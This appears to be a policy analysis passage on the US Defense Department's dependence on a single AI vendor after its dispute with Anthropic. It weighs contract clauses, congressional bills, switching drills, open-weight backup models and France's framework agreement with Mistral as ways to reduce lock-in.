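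In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, sees rapid approval of rival vendors as the government's structural protection against concentration, since it cannot build a frontier model to match theirs. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, questions how the country benefits if it loses access to one of the world's leading AI companies. Both arguments support keeping more developers eligible, even when officials dislike some of them.

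### The reported rule about two cleared laboratories

A rule requiring a second vendor may already have existed. The journalist Tina Nguyen (2026) reported in *Pete Hegseth’s Pentagon AI bro squad includes a former Uber executive* that a 2024 Biden memorandum had directed the Department to keep contracts with at least two frontier laboratories cleared for classified information.

The public text of President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) does not contain the order that Nguyen described. In it, Biden instructed a civilian institute to seek voluntary safety tests of "at least two" frontier models before their release. The memorandum had a classified annex, which may contain the order. Otherwise, Nguyen or her source may have confused the testing instruction with a purchasing rule.

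In the public text of his memorandum, Biden told officials to recommend, within 210 days, changes to purchasing rules that would attract more AI vendors and make their systems work together. The deadline was in May 2025, four months after he left office. The officials who write the rules only had to consider the recommendations. Trump later rescinded Biden's memorandum with one of his own.

Even if the two-laboratory order existed, contracts alone could not have prevented dependence on Claude. The Department signed agreements with four developers in July 2025, but six months later only Anthropic's model was cleared for classified use. Nguyen reports that the administration had been trying to fix the problem since the summer.

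Signing a new contract can be much quicker than bringing a new system into use. On 25 February 2026, Nguyen wrote that OpenAI was not close to a deal for classified work because it reportedly wanted to improve ChatGPT's safety features first. OpenAI announced a deal three days later, but Maven did not finish changing models for months. A more useful rule would count only models that had passed security review and recently completed real tasks on the network.

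### Purchasing guidance and a bill in Congress

In April 2025 the White House budget office told civilian agencies to protect themselves from lock-in when buying AI, including through terms on moving data and models, transferring knowledge and making prices clear. The guidance exempted national security systems, so it did not cover the networks where Claude was hardest to replace.

The *Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025*, Representative Sara Jacobs's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the Department of Defense to hold a competition each time it bought cloud computing, data infrastructure or a large general-purpose AI model. The Department would also have to keep exclusive rights to government data, and favour technology that works across several clouds unless this was infeasible or dangerous to national security.

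The bill would also bar vendors from using government data to improve their commercial products without permission. Vendors that did so would face fines or contract termination. Senior purchasing officials could grant exemptions from the data rules if they explained why. From January 2027, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would report each year on competition and concentration in the AI market, and the Department would publish a version of the report.

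These rules could have made NAVSEA's order for Microsoft's cloud harder to justify. They would have done less to reduce dependence on Claude, because a competition does not help much when only one model has approval to run on the network. Exclusive rights to data might also not cover the prompts and workflows built around a model. Palantir already lets the Army keep the data in Maven, but the Army still expected a replacement to take years.

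An annual report on vendor dependence would cost far less than a second supplier and could reveal a problem before a dispute did. It would be more useful if it listed the number of approved models that could perform each important task, rather than the number of companies with contracts.

Congress has been reluctant to force such terms on contractors. Both chambers passed fiscal 2026 defence authorisation bills that would have strengthened the military's right to repair its own equipment, but negotiators dropped those provisions from the final law. Vinh Nguyen, in his assessment of Trump's memorandum, urged Congress to put the memorandum's main elements into the next defence and intelligence bills. This would make the rules harder for a later president to discard, but a poorly written law could lock in a purchasing method that suits this year's models.

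### Contract terms that affect use, and terms that affect leaving

The "any lawful use" clause directly restores one policy option by letting the government set the rules of use within the law. There is good evidence that vendors will accept it. In February, *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (Axios, 2026) cited a source who said xAI had agreed to all lawful uses at any classification level. An official was confident that OpenAI and Google would follow, though others familiar with the talks were less sure. By May, all eight companies had accepted the Department's standard.

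The drawback was that Anthropic, which had one of the best models, was excluded. Officials hoped the new deals would persuade the company to drop its objections, according to press reports that Warren cited. A second source is supposed to strengthen a buyer's bargaining position in this way, but in October Anthropic was still fighting its exclusion in court.

The clause doesn't make it easier to switch vendors. Software built for ChatGPT still won't necessarily work with Grok, and a vendor that has accepted every lawful use can still charge more at renewal or decline to supply a new version. The clause also doesn't remove refusals that the developer has trained into the model.

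According to Scientific American, the hardest part of replacing Claude is reworking everything built around it. Kahn told the magazine that the military used the model more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an autonomous agent. Claude had no connection to systems that could launch a weapon. This limited role may help explain why the Department could replace it in about seven months. A model that manages long tasks across many systems could be much harder to replace, even under a contract that allows every lawful use.

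Other contract terms would deal more directly with leaving a vendor. A government could require the vendor to help its successor take over, give a year's notice before retiring a model, and let existing users keep running the model during a dispute. The notice Anthropic gave before retiring its Claude 3 models was much shorter than the time the Department needed to leave Anthropic.

In the earlier example of a ministry that loses $30m a month during a six-month disruption, a right to keep using the old model for those six months would avoid up to $180m in losses. The vendor would charge for that right and might reasonably refuse to remain responsible for an ageing model's faults. The ministry would also need a host that could keep the model running without the vendor's cooperation.

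### Portable software and practice switches

Model-neutral software, such as a routing program, makes it easier to switch vendors, especially if the government also owns the prompts, test questions and examples of good answers. Evidence from commercial and public software is encouraging. Most of the model replacements Kim studied changed little besides the model's name, and prompts often worked tolerably well on a rival model.

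The main objection to designing software for every model is that it may use only the features they all share. A ministry could lose more from years of weaker performance than it would save in a rare switch. It can limit the loss by using one vendor's special features where they matter most and keeping a simpler version of the workflow for other models. Someone has to maintain the simpler version, which may stop working unnoticed if nobody uses it.

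An office could practice switching models by, for example, sending 5% of its routine requests to a standby model every week and running entirely on that model for one day each quarter. Staff would learn how the standby model behaves, and engineers would find broken connections while the usual model was still available. The office would have to pay for duplicate computing and staff time, and some answers would be worse, so commanders would probably exclude urgent operations.

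A drill has to cover enough workflows to find those that fail when the model changes. If one workflow in 50 fails, a drill covering 20 chosen at random has about a 67% chance of finding no failures. With 150, the chance falls to about 5%. The Department of Energy's contractor relied on too small a sample when it estimated its conversion costs from a few test programs.

The Department has not published results from any such drill. In her July letter, Warren asked what internal tests it used to compare models from different vendors on the same task. The standard test methods and the AI test range that Trump ordered could help answer her question. The range would be most useful for comparing models if each vendor's model had to work inside the same military software, not just answer the same questions.

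Model-neutral software can also create dependence on its supplier. If Palantir's platform makes it easy to replace ChatGPT with Grok, the Department depends less on OpenAI but has more reason to stay with Palantir. The government would have to own the workflows' connections and records, or use published standards, to avoid shifting its dependence from the model to the integrator.

### Open-weight models on government computers

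A government that holds a copy of an open-weight model can keep running it after a dispute with the developer. It can also retrain the model to remove a refusal, if the licence allows this and the government's engineers know how. Holding a copy protects a service already in use better than any other measure available today.

Michael called the use of open-source models a new effort for the Department when he announced the May agreements. Nvidia publishes the weights of some models, and Reflection now aims to do the same. Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, trails the leading closed models by about six months. Amazon already has an agreement covering the classified networks, but this does not establish that the military is using Ergo there.

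Running Ergo on Amazon's cloud would protect the Department if Amazon stopped developing the model, but not if the company withdrew its hosting. To remove that dependence, the Department would need its own computers or a second approved cloud with enough spare capacity. Frontier models need a lot of expensive hardware, and chips kept idle for an emergency become outdated. A government could instead use the backup machines for research or less urgent work and reclaim them when needed.

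Open-weight models' lag behind closed ones matters much more for some work, such as cybersecurity, than for the rest. A ministry could therefore keep an open-weight model as an emergency backup and continue to buy a better closed model for everyday use. It would have to accept lower quality during an emergency and train staff to recognise which tasks they should then do themselves.

Developers may also stop publishing the weights of their best models. The ministry would still have its copy, but it would fall behind newer models. A multi-year agreement to fund new open versions could reduce this risk, though the ministry would then depend on the developer it funded.

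### State-run models and France's agreement with Mistral

The government could go further and train its own models. Trump's memorandum allows agencies to develop AI internally where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. It also directs the Department of Energy to work on AI for national security, including with private partners, through a programme called the Genesis Mission. Neither provision comes close to a plan for a public rival to ChatGPT or Claude.

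Vinh Nguyen doubts that the government could build its own frontier model. He describes the United States as a major buyer of AI that it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". Frontier companies have experienced staff, enormous computing resources and commercial revenue to pay for the next model. A government agency would have to compete with their salaries and might spend billions on a model that was already behind when it passed accreditation.

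Supporters of public capacity can reply that the state doesn't need to match every ability of a commercial model. A smaller model that handles the few tasks the military cannot interrupt would still make it safer to leave a vendor. The government could start from published weights and pool data and specialists across agencies instead of asking each to build its own system. Trump has ordered the data exchanges, special pay for AI specialists and a reserve of outside experts, but the effect of these measures on dependence is still unknown.

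Even a small public team could help the government as a buyer. Engineers who have trained and tested models would be better able to judge whether a vendor's refusal reflected a technical limit, or whether a quoted replacement cost was reasonable. The government would get this benefit even if its own model weren't the best, but it would have to keep skilled people after they become valuable to private companies.

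France has chosen a national company instead of a state-built model. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, an AI developer based in Paris. The agreement gives the armed forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models, which will run on French-controlled infrastructure. This should protect them from the kind of interruption the International Criminal Court's prosecutor faced after American sanctions.

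French law also applies to Mistral, so the government has more ways to regulate it than it would an American vendor. But France has few domestic alternatives if Mistral raises its prices, falls further behind the leading models or comes under foreign ownership. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, which would let the ministry keep an existing system running while it looked for another supplier.

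It is too early to tell how the arrangement will perform in a dispute. Choosing a national supplier can also strengthen that supplier's position, because ministers may be reluctant to abandon a company they have promoted as a source of independence. France could limit this risk by keeping a second open-weight model ready on its own computers. Even a model developed abroad would serve, since its developer could not withdraw a copy France already held.
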